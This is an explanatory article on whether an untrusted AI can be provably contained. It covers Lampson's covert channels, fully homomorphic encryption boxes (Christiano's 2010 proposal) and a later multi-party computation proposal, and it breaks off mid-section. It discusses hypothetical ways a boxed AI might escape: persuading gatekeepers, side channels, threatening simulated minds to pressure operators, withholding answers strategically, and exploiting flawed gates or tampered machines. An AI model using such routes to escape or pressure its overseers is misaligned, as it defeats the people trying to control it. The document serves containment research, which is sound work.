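# Cryptographic boxes and undecidability arguments: can an untrusted AI be provably contained?

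## What containment means and what a mathematical proof can say about it

AI containment is the practice of keeping an AI from affecting the outside world except through channels that its operators have approved. Writers also call it boxing or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three words as synonyms. The purpose of containment is to let people use a program they do not trust, perhaps because nobody understands how it works inside, without letting it do harm.

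*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes containing a human-level AI as a special case of handling untrusted code, which security engineers have done for decades. The added difficulty is that developers find out whether a system is safe by testing it, and a capable enough system might tamper with the test, copy itself to another computer or talk the tester into something dangerous. Developers may therefore have no safe way to check whether a system is safe to test. Babcock and his colleagues proposed layering many ordinary protections, and their 2017 paper presented containment as a tool for studying such systems, not as a long-term solution. They also looked up the main products for isolating programs and found that critical vulnerabilities had been discovered in every one within the previous two years.

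That record explains the appeal of a proof. Fixing known holes leaves unknown ones open, but a theorem also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as its assumptions hold. Two branches of mathematics are relevant. Cryptographers can run a program in a form that the machines running it cannot read. Computability theorists have proved limits on what programs can determine about other programs, and some researchers conclude from these limits that guaranteed containment is impossible.

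### Three routes out

A contained program can affect the outside world through outputs that people read or act on, and through any network connections and tools it has. It can also leak information through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation, such as radiation, heat or timing.

Outputs are the hardest channel to close because they are the reason for running the program. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites the philosopher David Chalmers for the view that a box from which no information escapes is impossible, or at least pointless. But outputs can persuade people to release the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in a role-playing experiment and convinced people playing the gatekeeper to let him out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. Babcock and colleagues report that others repeated the result. Because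 humans played both parts, the experiment is much better evidence about gatekeepers than about AI. Narrower outputs, such as pictures, are also risky because they can hide a message or contain data that exploits a bug in the software that displays them. Operators could restrict the system to a few multiple-choice answers, but that would remove most of its usefulness.

Network and tool access matters most for today's AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, open files and call other software. The usual protection is a sandbox, an environment that shows a program only part of the computer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists three requirements for an agent's sandbox: a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, and no passwords or other credentials unless someone grants them explicitly. The protection is incomplete if any component can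 reach an unrestricted command line or an unfiltered channel. The paper gives the example of IronClaw, an agent framework that runs a tool in a restricted environment when the agent calls it directly, but not when the call passes through a separate server.

A computer still has side channels after its network cable is unplugged. It emits faint radio signals as it works, and a program could in principle send a message by adjusting its computation to vary these signals. Shielding against this exists but is used mostly by the military.

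### Lampson's confinement problem

The computer scientist Butler Lampson gave the problem its classic form in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else. The customer wants the result of the computation but doesn't want any of the data to reach the service's owner.

Some of the leaks on his list are obvious, such as the service writing the data into a file that the owner will collect later, or sending the owner a message. Others are harder to spot. The owner has to see the bill, so the service can encode a few bits in the amount charged. If the operating system stops anyone from writing to a file while another program is reading it, a service with permission only to read can open a file to signal a one and close it to signal a zero. The owner learns which by trying to write to the file.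 With three such files, one for the data and two to keep the parties in step, the service can send a steady stream of bits. The service can also alternate between heavy computing and disk access, so that another program can detect the computer speeding up and slowing down. That channel is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code makes it reliable as long as the service has any effect on the computer's speed.

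Lampson sorted these channels into storage (such as files), legitimate channels (the bill) and covert channels, which nobody designed for communication. Shmatikov's teaching slides on the paper, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, add power consumption to the covert channels, so the side channels discussed in AI containment are covert channels under a later name.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. This works but is impractical, since even reading a disk requires calling the operating system. He therefore allowed a confined program to call others if they were also confined or were trusted. For the legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the customer specifies in advance everything sent through them. For instance, the customer works out the bill, and the owner may only accept it or turn the job down.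 The operating system must then enforce those specifications, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unneeded disk accesses. Lampson expected this to take substantial resources, so as a less demanding alternative he suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

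All of these rules assume a complete list of the channels, and Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to draw one up for a system of even moderate complexity. His own examples were the ones he had been able to think of. Half a century later, *Kairos* (2026) relies on the same assumption in its design for a monitor that checks every outside effect of an AI agent. Its guarantees hold however the agent behaves, provided that the monitored channels are the only ones, the company supplying the model does not collude with an attacker, and the host computer and the monitor work correctly. Those assumptions are reasonable, but a real escape would probably happen because one of them failed.

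Lampson was worried about secrets leaking. The operator of an untrusted AI worries about its effects on the world, but most of Lampson's analysis still applies, because an effect needs a channel just as a leak does. The limit on the leakage rate carries over less well. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting how many bits escape need not limit the harm they do. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging fact in a medical record rather than an arbitrary fragment. A program that can reason, and that shares enough background knowledge with the recipient, can use a single bit to reveal whether the patient has a particular diagnosis. The argument is conceptual, and he grants that the old limits still work where the harm is spread thinly over many bits. But when a boxed AI answers questions of the form "is this design safe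 to build?", the harm is concentrated in a one-bit answer.

### Keys, and messages that nobody can tell apart

Cryptography deals with one part of this rigorously, namely how data can lie in full view of a stranger without telling the stranger anything.

Traditionally, a sender scrambles a message with a secret key and the receiver unscrambles it with the same key, so they must first exchange the key by some safe route, such as a courier. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) proposed to split the key in two. The public key, which anyone may know, can only encrypt. Decrypting takes the private key, which its owner never shares. The two keys are mathematically related, so the scheme depends on it taking far too long to calculate the private key from the public one. Diffie and Hellman gave the example of a calculation that takes 10^100 instructions. A machine that has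 only the public key can then encrypt data that it cannot decrypt.

It is tempting to define a secure scheme as one where an attacker cannot recover the message. That is too weak, since an attacker who learns half of the message, or only whether it was a yes or a no, has already learned something. Cryptographers use a stricter test, called semantic security, which works like a game:

1. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
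2. Someone else picks one of them at random, encrypts it and hands over the result, the ciphertext.
3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time, and the scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better. Encryption must therefore be randomized. If a message always produced the same ciphertext under a given public key, the attacker could encrypt m₀, compare the result with the ciphertext they were given, and guess correctly every time.

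The attacker in this game knows everything about the scheme except the secret. Reyzin, in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, traces this convention to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held in 1883 that the key is all we can hope to keep secret. The convention suits AI containment because an untrusted AI may have read every paper on the method used to contain it.

A cryptographic box runs a whole AI in encrypted or secret-shared form, so that what it computes is hidden from the machines running it. It can be built with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without the secret key. Encryption is normally used to protect data from outsiders, but here it keeps the AI from passing anything intelligible to the machines around it.

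### Two strengths of secrecy

The value of a secrecy proof depends on what it assumes about the attacker. The strongest kind assumes nothing about the attacker's computing power, and the smallest example uses a one-bit message and a one-bit key.

Let the message m be 0 or 1, and let a fair coin toss set the key k to 0 or 1. The ciphertext is c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

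| Message m | Key k | Ciphertext c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether the message m is 0 or 1, the ciphertext c is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Someone who sees only c therefore learns nothing about m, however much they compute. The receiver, who knows the key k, computes c ⊕ k to recover m. Repeating this with a new coin toss for every bit gives the one-time pad. This kind of secrecy is information-theoretic security, which Diffie and Hellman called "unconditional".

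The key must be as long as the message and must never be used twice. Anyone who holds two ciphertexts made with the same key can combine them to cancel the key, leaving m₁ ⊕ m₂, which reveals where the two messages differ. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which put the subject on a mathematical footing, Claude Shannon showed that no scheme can provide the same secrecy with a shorter key. Reyzin gives the full argument. If an eavesdropper saw a ciphertext that no key could produce from some message, they could rule out that message and would have learned something. So every possible message needs a key that links it to the ciphertext. Each key decrypts the ciphertext to only one message, so there must be at least as many keys as messages.

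Most practical encryption is only computationally secure, with a short key protecting a great deal of data. The ciphertext then usually contains enough information to determine the message, and the only protection is the amount of computation needed to extract it. Diffie and Hellman describe this work as finite but impossibly large. An attacker with unlimited time could try every key.

Proofs of computational security are conditional. They typically show that anyone who could break the scheme efficiently could also efficiently solve some famous problem, such as splitting very large numbers into their prime factors. A scheme based on factoring is therefore safe if factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. People believe factoring is hard because able mathematicians have long tried and failed to find a fast method, but that is weaker evidence when the attacker may be a better mathematician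 than any of them.

### The halting problem

The impossibility results build on the Turing machine, an idealised computer described in Turing (1936), *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has an endless tape of symbols and a finite number of internal states. At each step it reads one symbol and, depending on that symbol and its current state, writes a symbol, changes state and moves along the tape or stays put. A universal Turing machine can take a description of any other Turing machine as input and reproduce its behaviour. Under the Church–Turing thesis, a widely held assumption, Turing machines can compute whatever any computer can, so results about them apply to programs in any ordinary programming language.

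The halting problem is to find a method that can determine whether any given program will finish or run forever. No such method exists, and the proof is short. Strachey (1965) published a version of it in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, explaining that Turing had once given him a proof in a railway carriage but that he had forgotten the details.

Suppose that someone has written a perfect checker T. Given any program, T always finishes, and it correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever". Now write a program P that does the following:

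1. Run T on P itself.
2. If the answer is "stops", go round in a loop forever.
3. If the answer is "runs forever", stop.

P loops forever if T outputs that it stops, and stops if T outputs that it runs forever. Either way T is wrong about P, which contradicts the assumption that T is perfect, so no such T exists. P's reference to itself is legitimate, since programmers routinely write routines that mention themselves by name. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) had a computer program check a version of the argument after they gave it the definitions and intermediate steps.

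The halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm always stops with the right answer on every input. The proof shows that every checker fails on some program. The program P that defeats T was built specifically to defeat T, and another checker may well get P right. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which bases an argument against containment on the halting problem, glosses the theorem as meaning that "not every program can be predicted to halt (or not)". This can be misread as saying that certain individual programs are beyond prediction.

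No single program can defeat every checker. For any given program, either an algorithm that always answers "stops" or one that always answers "runs forever" is correct. Finding out which one may be very hard, but the halting theorem does not rule it out. Nor does the theorem rule out a method that works for a whole family of programs. For example, a program without loops or any other way of repeating a step always stops, so a checker that handles only such programs is easy to write.

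### Two forms of claim

Claims of proof about containment mostly take one of two forms. The cryptographic form is "this scheme is secure if problem X is hard". Such a proof applies to a particular scheme and covers every attacker who lacks the key and has realistic computing power, including attackers who use methods nobody has imagined. (Information-theoretic security does not depend on X being hard, but it still depends on who holds which key.) The proof covers only what the attacker sees in the mathematical definition, which normally includes the ciphertext but not the heat of the processor. It also covers only secrecy, so it does not establish that the decrypted answer is safe to act on.

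Computability theory gives claims of the form "no algorithm decides property Y for every program". Y may be stopping or, by an extension called Rice's theorem, any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Such a claim does not depend on unproved assumptions about hard problems, and faster computers will not overturn it. But it does not establish whether a particular program has the property, or what a checker can do for a restricted class of programs. This claim and the cryptographic one can both be true of the same AI, because running a program under encryption does not require predicting what it will do.

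## Christiano's 2010 proposal to run an AI under homomorphic encryption

Paul Christiano proposed a cryptographic box for an untrusted AI in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong. He later became known as an AI alignment researcher, but in the post's comments he called himself a cryptographer, not an AI researcher. He wanted to get useful work out of an AI that might be hostile and much cleverer than its operators.

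Christiano thought that cutting the AI off from people and networks was not enough, because the computer would still have side channels and he found it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. He therefore looked for a way to run the AI without any detectable effect, and proposed fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). Cryptographers had wanted FHE so that a company could process its customers' data without reading it.

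### Arithmetic on encrypted bits

Computing on unreadable data sounds contradictory, but a scheme by the cryptographers van Dijk, Gentry, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan does it with whole-number arithmetic. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the sender picks a small random number r and a large random number q and computes the ciphertext

c = m + 2r + pq

The key holder decrypts by dividing c by p and looking at the remainder. As long as m + 2r is smaller than p, the remainder is m + 2r, which is odd if m is 1 and even if m is 0. With p = 1001, two encryptions might look like this:

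| Bit m | r | q | Ciphertext c | Remainder after dividing by 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 17 | 17,024 | 7 |
| 0 | 2 | 23 | 23,027 | 4 |

A machine that has the two ciphertexts but not p can add them to get 40,051. The key holder divides that by 1001 and gets a remainder of 11, which is odd, so the decrypted bit is 1, the exclusive or (XOR) of the two bits. If the machine multiplies the ciphertexts, it gets 392,011,648, which leaves a remainder of 28. That is even, so the decrypted bit is 0, the AND of the two bits (AND gives 1 only if both bits are 1). The method works because the remainders add and multiply along with the ciphertexts, so here 7 + 4 = 11 and 7 × 4 = 28.

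XOR and AND are enough to build the other logic gates. Adding 1 to a ciphertext flips the bit inside it, which gives NOT, and combining NOT with AND gives OR. Processors consist of such gates, so a circuit of XORs and ANDs can reproduce whatever a computer does in a fixed number of steps.

The scheme can also have a public key, a list of encryptions of 0. Someone who knows that 23,027 is an encryption of 0 can add 1 to get 23,028, an encryption of 1, without knowing p. In practice the sender adds up a random selection from a long list, so nobody can recognise the result.

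The term 2r is there for security. Without it, encryptions of 0 would be exact multiples of p, such as 17,017 and 23,023, and Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor would recover p = 1001 in four divisions. Applied to 17,024 and 23,027, the same algorithm gives 1, which does not reveal p. Recovering p from many such near-multiples is the approximate GCD problem. It is easy for numbers this small, but the known attacks take exponentially long when p has thousands of digits and q is far longer.

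### Noise and bootstrapping

Cryptographers call the small part of the ciphertext, m + 2r, its noise. Every operation makes the noise grow, and multiplication makes it grow fastest. Take the sixth power of 17,024. The answer should be 1, because 1 AND 1 is 1 however often one repeats it. But the noise is now 7⁶ = 117,649, which is much larger than p. Dividing by 1001 removes 117 × 1001 and leaves 532, an even number, so the key holder reads a 0. (The noise has already outgrown p by the fourth power. The fourth and fifth powers still decrypt correctly by luck, because the division removes an even multiple of 1001 and so doesn't change odd to even.)

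A scheme like this is only somewhat homomorphic, because it can handle short calculations but not one as long as running an AI. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos had suggested in 1978 that encryption without such a limit might be possible, but they couldn't find a secure scheme. Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *SoK*, credit Craig Gentry with proposing the first candidate in 2009, a year before Christiano's post.

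Gentry's solution starts from the fact that decryption removes all the noise. The machine can't decrypt, since it doesn't have the key, but it can carry out the decryption procedure under a second layer of encryption. This is called bootstrapping:

1. The key holder creates a second pair of keys, encrypts the first secret key with the second public key, and gives the result to the machine.
2. When a ciphertext made with the first key becomes too noisy, the machine encrypts that ciphertext, bit by bit, with the second public key.
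3. The machine now has the noisy ciphertext and the first secret key, both encrypted under the second key. It runs the decryption procedure on them as a circuit of XORs and ANDs.
4. The output is an encryption of the original bit under the second key. The old noise has gone, and the only noise left is what step 3 added.

This can go on indefinitely with a third key, a fourth and so on. It works only if the scheme can run its own decryption procedure and then one more gate before the noise gets too large. The whole-number scheme falls just short, because decryption involves dividing by p, which takes too many multiplications. Its designers therefore published a hint, a long list of numbers of which a few, known only to the key holder, add up to roughly 1/p. The machine can then do most of the division in advance. This requires the further assumption that attackers can't work out which few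 numbers to add.

### What modern schemes assume

Most later schemes rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Joye's *SoK* (2022), another survey, lists six schemes that followed Gentry's and explains that lattice-based ciphertexts must contain noise to be secure.

The usual assumption is that a problem called learning with errors (LWE) is hard. Take a large table A of random numbers and a secret list of numbers s, and compute As + e, where e is a list of small random errors and all the arithmetic is modulo some number q. Without the errors, anyone could recover s from A and As by elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. The errors prevent this because each step of elimination magnifies them until they obscure the answer. The LWE assumption is that no efficient algorithm can even distinguish As + e from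 a list of random numbers. As Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan recount, Regev showed that if certain standard lattice problems are hard in their worst cases, LWE is hard on average, not just in a few unusual instances.

Bootstrapping adds a less comfortable assumption, called circular security, that a scheme remains secure when it encrypts its own secret key. Using a fresh key for every stage would require a list of keys as long as the computation, so cryptographers encrypt the secret key under its own public key and use the same pair throughout. Semantic security doesn't cover this, because its definition only considers messages the attacker chooses, and the attacker can't choose a key they don't know. Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan illustrate the risk with a scheme that is secure until somebody encrypts its secret key, when it outputs the key in the clear. Fifteen years after Gentry's work,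 nobody had proved circular security for the LWE-based FHE schemes, and their designers assumed it. Other cryptographers had proposed related assumptions for a different purpose, and attacks broke those shortly after publication.

An AI's operator could avoid relying on circular security by deciding beforehand how long the AI will run and using a levelled scheme, which handles circuits only up to a chosen depth (the length of the longest chain of gates in which each takes the previous one's output as input). Several levelled schemes are secure assuming only LWE. Their keys grow with the depth, however, and running an AI for a long time takes a very deep circuit, so the keys would be very large.

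### The scheme in order

Christiano called his imaginary AI Hal. Hal can improve itself, and nobody knows whether it is friendly, which in the forum's vocabulary means that its goals are compatible with human welfare. The operator wants Hal to design an AI that is friendly, and Christiano supposed, "optimistically", that researchers already have an automatic test for some class of friendly AIs. The scheme in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* then runs as follows:

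1. The operator generates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one well away from the machine that will run Hal.
2. The operator encrypts Hal's code with the public key, along with the task and whatever information about the world Hal may need.
3. The machine runs an interpreter, a publicly known program that executes other programs. Here the program it executes is Hal's encrypted code, so every intermediate result is encrypted too.
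4. After a set time the operator stops the run and destroys Hal, keeping only its encrypted output.
5. The machine applies the friendliness test to that output, still under encryption. The result is a single encrypted bit, which is 1 if the output passed.
6. The operator decrypts this bit. If it is 0, they decrypt nothing else.
7. If the bit is 1, the machine runs the AI that Hal designed, also under encryption, and the operator decrypts only the message which that AI produces.

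The interpreter in step 3 puzzled several readers. One objected that FHE hides data but not programs, and cited a proof by Barak and colleagues that no general method can obfuscate every program. Obfuscating a program means scrambling it so that it still works but reveals nothing about how it works. Christiano replied that a program is just data to the interpreter that runs it. The proof doesn't apply to FHE, because the output of a program run under FHE stays encrypted, whereas anyone can read the output of an obfuscated program.

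The test in steps 5 and 6 is an output gate. Until the operator decrypts the gate's bit, the scheme's safety depends only on the encryption.

### Why a detectable effect would break the encryption

Christiano claimed that the encrypted run "has no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world", provided that the secret key is sufficiently isolated. He argued that anyone who could detect an effect could also break the encryption. This reduction uses the guessing game that defines semantic security.

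Suppose that the claim is false. Then there is some detector D, a procedure anyone can carry out without the secret key, which responds more often when the machine runs Hal than when it runs a harmless program. D might be a thermometer or a radio receiver. An attacker can use it to win the game:

1. The attacker submits Hal's code as m₀ and a harmless program, padded to the same length, as m₁.
2. Someone else encrypts one of them at random and hands over the ciphertext.
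3. The attacker runs the public interpreter on the ciphertext, just as Hal's operator would, and applies D.
4. If D responds, the attacker guesses m₀, and otherwise m₁.

Let a be the probability that D responds to Hal, and b the probability that it responds to the harmless program. The attacker then guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + (a − b)/2. If D responds to Hal 90% of the time and to the harmless program 10% of the time, the attacker is right 90% of the time. But semantic security means no realistic attacker is right noticeably more than half the time, so no such detector exists.

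The proof becomes weaker for long programs. Schemes like the one above encrypt each bit separately, so the full argument changes Hal's code into the harmless program one bit at a time. If the code has L bits, a gap of a − b over the whole program guarantees only a gap of (a − b)/L at some single bit. Boxing a trillion-bit program therefore requires encryption with a much larger security margin than encrypting an email does.

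"Detectable" is broad here because D can be any physical measurement, including one that nobody has invented. The proof therefore applies to side channels without listing them, which is an advance on Lampson's approach, which needed a complete list. Visible harm is also detectable, because if Hal could cause a disaster just by computing, the attacker could win the game by waiting to see whether one happened.

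The argument assumes that an efficient computer, perhaps a quantum one, could imitate the machine, its surroundings and the detector. Like any proof of computational security, it also assumes that the underlying mathematical problem is hard. Christiano listed several ways he could be wrong, such as unexpected physics or a problem that turns out to be easy for quantum computers. But he added that "there is no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right."

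Readers tried to find ways around the proof. One suggested that Hal could send something like Morse code by alternating pauses with long and short computations. Christiano answered that an encrypted computation cannot pause. The machine performs the same sequence of operations whatever the data, because skipping any would reveal something about the data. This is one reason FHE is so slow. Another reader pointed out that Hal might have the public key and could search for messages whose ciphertexts spell something out. That fails because encryption is randomized and Hal doesn't have the random numbers.

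The proof does not cover effects that Hal shares with the harmless program, such as using electricity or letting an observer see the code's length and running time. It also does not cover what people do because they know, or believe, that Hal is in the box. One commenter imagined that Hal might create humanlike minds inside the box and threaten to torture them unless the operator released it. The operator would receive no message, but could work out that the threat was likely and feel pressured by it. Christiano replied that this kind of pressure would exist as soon as someone had written Hal's code, so running the code under encryption adds nothing to it. His reply seems right about the machine, whose behaviour looks the same whether or not Hal carries out the threat, but it is less clearly right about people. Another commenter thought that people would feel more pressure from a running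 AI than from a file on a disk.

### Where the key is

The detector in the proof works without the secret key, but somebody needs that key to read an answer. The scheme therefore involves two computers with different security requirements. In a comment written years later, Christiano explained that the computer running the encrypted AI can leak freely, because the proof already treats it as an adversary. The computer that generates the keys, encrypts the code and decrypts the result must not leak at all.

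That second computer has side channels too. Christiano warned in the original post that computations with the key usually give off some information as radiation, which a powerful enough AI might recover from detailed sensor data. He thought that doing them on a quantum computer would probably prevent this. He also hoped to destroy the full key and keep a restricted one that could decrypt only approved outputs. This would stop an operator from decrypting a rejected output out of curiosity, a weakness raised in the comments. But no such restricted key existed, and he suspected that it was impossible on ordinary computers, though perhaps not on quantum ones. In the later comment, he noted that credible proposals had since appeared for indistinguishability obfuscation, which he thought would suit the purpose better than FHE but would be even slower.

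Decryption can also reveal the key, as the whole-number scheme shows. Suppose an attacker knows only that p is an odd number between 512 and 1024, and can persuade the key holder to decrypt numbers the attacker chooses. An even number smaller than p decrypts to 0, because it is its own remainder. An even number between p and 2p decrypts to 1, because subtracting the odd number p makes it odd. The attacker therefore learns from each decryption whether p is above or below the chosen number. There are 256 candidates, so eight decryptions that each halve the candidates leave only 1001.

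Hal cannot do this on its own, because it decides which bit its output contains, but the interpreter and the encryption determine which ciphertext carries that bit. The risk comes from bugs or from outsiders who tamper with the machine. A machine that does bootstrapping holds an encrypted copy of the secret key, and a tampered one could output that copy as Hal's answer. It could also skip the friendliness test and encrypt a 1 with the public key, which the operator would see as a pass. FHE keeps data secret but doesn't guarantee that the machine did the right computation. This doesn't matter before the first decryption, but from then on the operator has to know that the machine followed the agreed procedure.

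Excess noise can also leak information. The sixth power of 17,024 decrypts wrongly only because 1001 fits into 117,649 an odd number of times, so anyone who learns of the error learns something about p. The operator has to leave so much room for noise that errors practically never happen.

### Can anyone check a finished AI?

Christiano thought the weak point of his scheme was the friendliness test, not the encryption, and most of his critics agreed. The main objection in the comments came from a writer whom other participants identify as Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that the scheme is useful only if people can build a hostile superintelligence, cannot yet build a friendly AI directly, and can still prove that an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence is friendly. He thought this combination very improbable.

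The proof methods he had in mind start from a fairly simple AI with well-meaning builders and are meant to preserve the builders' good intentions while the AI rewrites itself, perhaps a billion times. They would not work on a finished AI from a hostile source, where there are no good intentions to preserve. Checking such an AI would take considerably stronger methods. On this view, people who had those methods could probably build a friendly AI themselves and wouldn't need Hal.

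Christiano replied that this underestimates how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof. The operator needs a formal language in which to state what friendliness is, not a method for finding proofs of it. The gate can then require Hal to supply a proof along with its design.

A formal proof may be hard to find, but checking it is mechanical. Each line must be an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof, or must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. For example, if one line is "A" and another is "if A then B", a later line may be "B". A short program can check this line by line, and it always finishes. Since the checker is an ordinary program, it can run under FHE as an output gate if the operator sets a maximum length for the proof.

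The halting theorem does not rule out such a gate, because the gate need not be right about every program. It rejects any program that comes without a valid proof, including many friendly ones. A commenter observed that these mistakes are tolerable, but accepting even one unfriendly program is not. Christiano was particularly worried about wrong acceptances, because a superhuman intelligence would search for exactly the cases that the test gets wrong.

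He also argued that any theory good enough to build a friendly AI would already contain a test of this kind. If Yudkowsky's methods worked, there would be a program X known to be friendly and a set of changes that preserve friendliness. One could then ask Hal for a list of permitted changes that lead from X to its own design, and the gate would check them one by one. This is a good answer to the claim that the gate needs stronger proof methods, but a weak answer to the claim about timing, since people who have X and the permitted changes already have a friendly AI and may be able to improve it without Hal's help.

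When a commenter listed the premise that verifying a proof of friendliness is easier than producing one, Yudkowsky (apparently) replied that it was false, but gave up explaining why because the explanation was getting too long. The premise looks sound for formal proofs, but the difficulty is in defining friendliness. Another commenter said the problem was choosing the axioms, not proving the theorems. If the definition has a gap, Hal can find a dangerous AI that satisfies it and supply a flawless proof. Christiano had partly conceded this in his reply, accepting that stating friendliness formally might be as hard as the original problem.

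Christiano later added a note to the post agreeing with the many people who had pointed out that certifying friendliness is probably incredibly difficult. He still thought it was likely to be much easier than creating a friendly AI, but he no longer wanted the scheme to depend on certification.

### Questions with one checkable answer

The same note proposes a narrower use for the box. The operator poses a problem with exactly one correct answer, and the gate releases the output only if it is correct. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) likewise treats extracting a friendly AI as only one possible use of such a box.

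Factoring a large number into primes is a good example. If the factors must be listed in order of size, there is only one correct answer, and the gate can check it by confirming that each factor is prime and multiplying them together. Any change to the output would make it wrong, so Hal cannot hide a message in it and can only choose whether to answer.

Most useful questions have more than one acceptable answer, and Christiano recognised that Hal could influence people by choosing among them. If N different answers would pass the gate, the choice can carry up to log₂ N bits, so 1,024 acceptable answers let Hal send up to 10 bits of its own choosing. A working computer program or an engineering design has an enormous number of acceptable variants. Christiano suggested in the comments that the operator could release less than the full answer. For example, Hal might look for a short program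 that correctly predicts some physical data, and the gate would report only whether it had found one. The operator could then learn that a simple explanation exists without seeing it. Even that one bit could do harm if an important decision depended on it, as Schroeder de Witt's argument about one-bit leaks suggests.

A commenter asked why the gate, a simple program, should resist being taken over by a superintelligence that had failed to get out any other way. Christiano answered that Hal no longer exists when the gate runs. Only a string of bits of an agreed length remains, and programmers can already prove how a simple enough program treats every possible string. His rule was never to use a gate too complicated to verify. Another participant preferred to combine several gates, arguing that if each has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that Hal can exploit, Hal fools two of them only 25%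 of the time. A critic pointed out that this calculation holds only if the flaws are independent, and saw no way of ever establishing that. Christiano's rule is better because it doesn't depend on assuming independence, although it limits the operator to questions that a simple gate can judge.

Hal may also decline to answer. The encryption makes a refusal harmless but gives Hal no reason to cooperate. A commenter on the original post argued that silence might be Hal's best strategy, because the operators may then try again with a similar AI and more computing power, and that AI would be more likely to serve Hal's goals than any friendly one Hal could have designed. Christiano's follow-up post of December 2010, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, takes the box for granted and replaces the AI with a genie that hates its owner and can speak only through a magical filter. He conceded at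 the outset that the owner of such a genie cannot hope to gain anything from it.

In the later comment about leaky computers, Christiano wrote that he still thought the cryptography was fine but no longer endorsed the proposal or considered it interesting.

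## Splitting the computation among three parties: Terrisse's 2026 proposal

Christiano's box is secure only as long as a mathematical problem stays hard, and FHE makes it very slow. Lysandre Terrisse, a university student, set out in 2023 to remove both weaknesses. He wanted a box that even an observer with unlimited computing power could not see into. His first attempt needed a quantum computer and failed. In a July 2026 LessWrong post, he proposed using secure multi-party computation (MPC) instead, in which several parties jointly compute on data split among them without any of them learning it.

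Terrisse expects less from the box than Christiano did. When a commenter on the first plan asked why anyone would run an AI whose output they cannot see, Terrisse replied that he didn't think running a superintelligence was ever useful, but that if somebody ran one anyway, he would rather they ran it in a box.

### The quantum scheme that leaked

The first plan, *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, appeared in December 2023. It relied on a scheme that Liang (2013) built from the quantum version of the one-time pad in *Symmetric quantum fully homomorphic encryption with perfect security*. Terrisse reported that encryption would make a program at most three times slower.

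About five months later he published *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy*, which describes a flaw in the scheme. With ordinary bits, a controlled-NOT gate flips the second of two bits if the first is 1. In Liang's scheme the key stays the same when the machine applies this gate, so the ciphertext changes exactly when the hidden bits do. The machine can therefore compare the ciphertext before and after the gate to find the first bit, which is 1 if the ciphertext changed and 0 if it didn't. Whole programs leak in the same way. For example, a program that returns to its starting state every three steps produces a ciphertext that repeats every three steps.

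Terrisse emailed Liang about the flaw and got no answer, but the argument is short enough for readers to check. The scheme was an odd choice for a box anyway, because its evaluation step depends on the secret key, as Liang states in the abstract, and the machine that runs a boxed AI must not have that key.

Terrisse tried to repair the scheme by giving the key to one person, Kevin, and the ciphertext to another, Charlie. Suppose the message bits are 1 and 0 and the random key bits are 1 and 1, so the ciphertext bits are 0 and 1. Each person takes the XOR of his own two bits, which gives Kevin 0 and Charlie 1. The XOR of their results is 1, the same as the XOR of the message bits, and neither has learned anything about the message. But when Terrisse had a computer try every pair of two-bit functions that Kevin and Charlie could apply, it found only functions that can be built from XOR gates,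 which excludes AND. Similarly, the quantum version could handle the Clifford gates, a standard set that is not enough for general computing, but not the T gate that would complete the set, at least without extra qubits.

Earlier work had already given reason to doubt that one machine could do better. Liang and Yang (2015), in *Quantum fully homomorphic encryption scheme based on quantum fault-tolerant construction*, report a proof by Yu and colleagues that perfectly secret quantum homomorphic encryption needs at least log₂|S| qubits to store the encrypted result, where |S| is the number of different computations the scheme allows. There are 2^(2^n) yes-or-no functions of n bits, so a scheme that allows all of them needs at least 2^n qubits, or about 10^15 for 50 input bits. The theorem doesn't rule out an efficient, perfectly secret scheme for a box, which could run the same interpreter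 every time, but it suggests that such a scheme is unlikely.

### Hiding a number in a line

Kevin and Charlie were already doing a simple form of MPC. In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (*Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*) and Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård (*Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols*) independently showed how to compute any function this way if there are more parties. The two groups' results were almost the same. Terrisse's 2026 post uses a simplified version of the second group's protocol.

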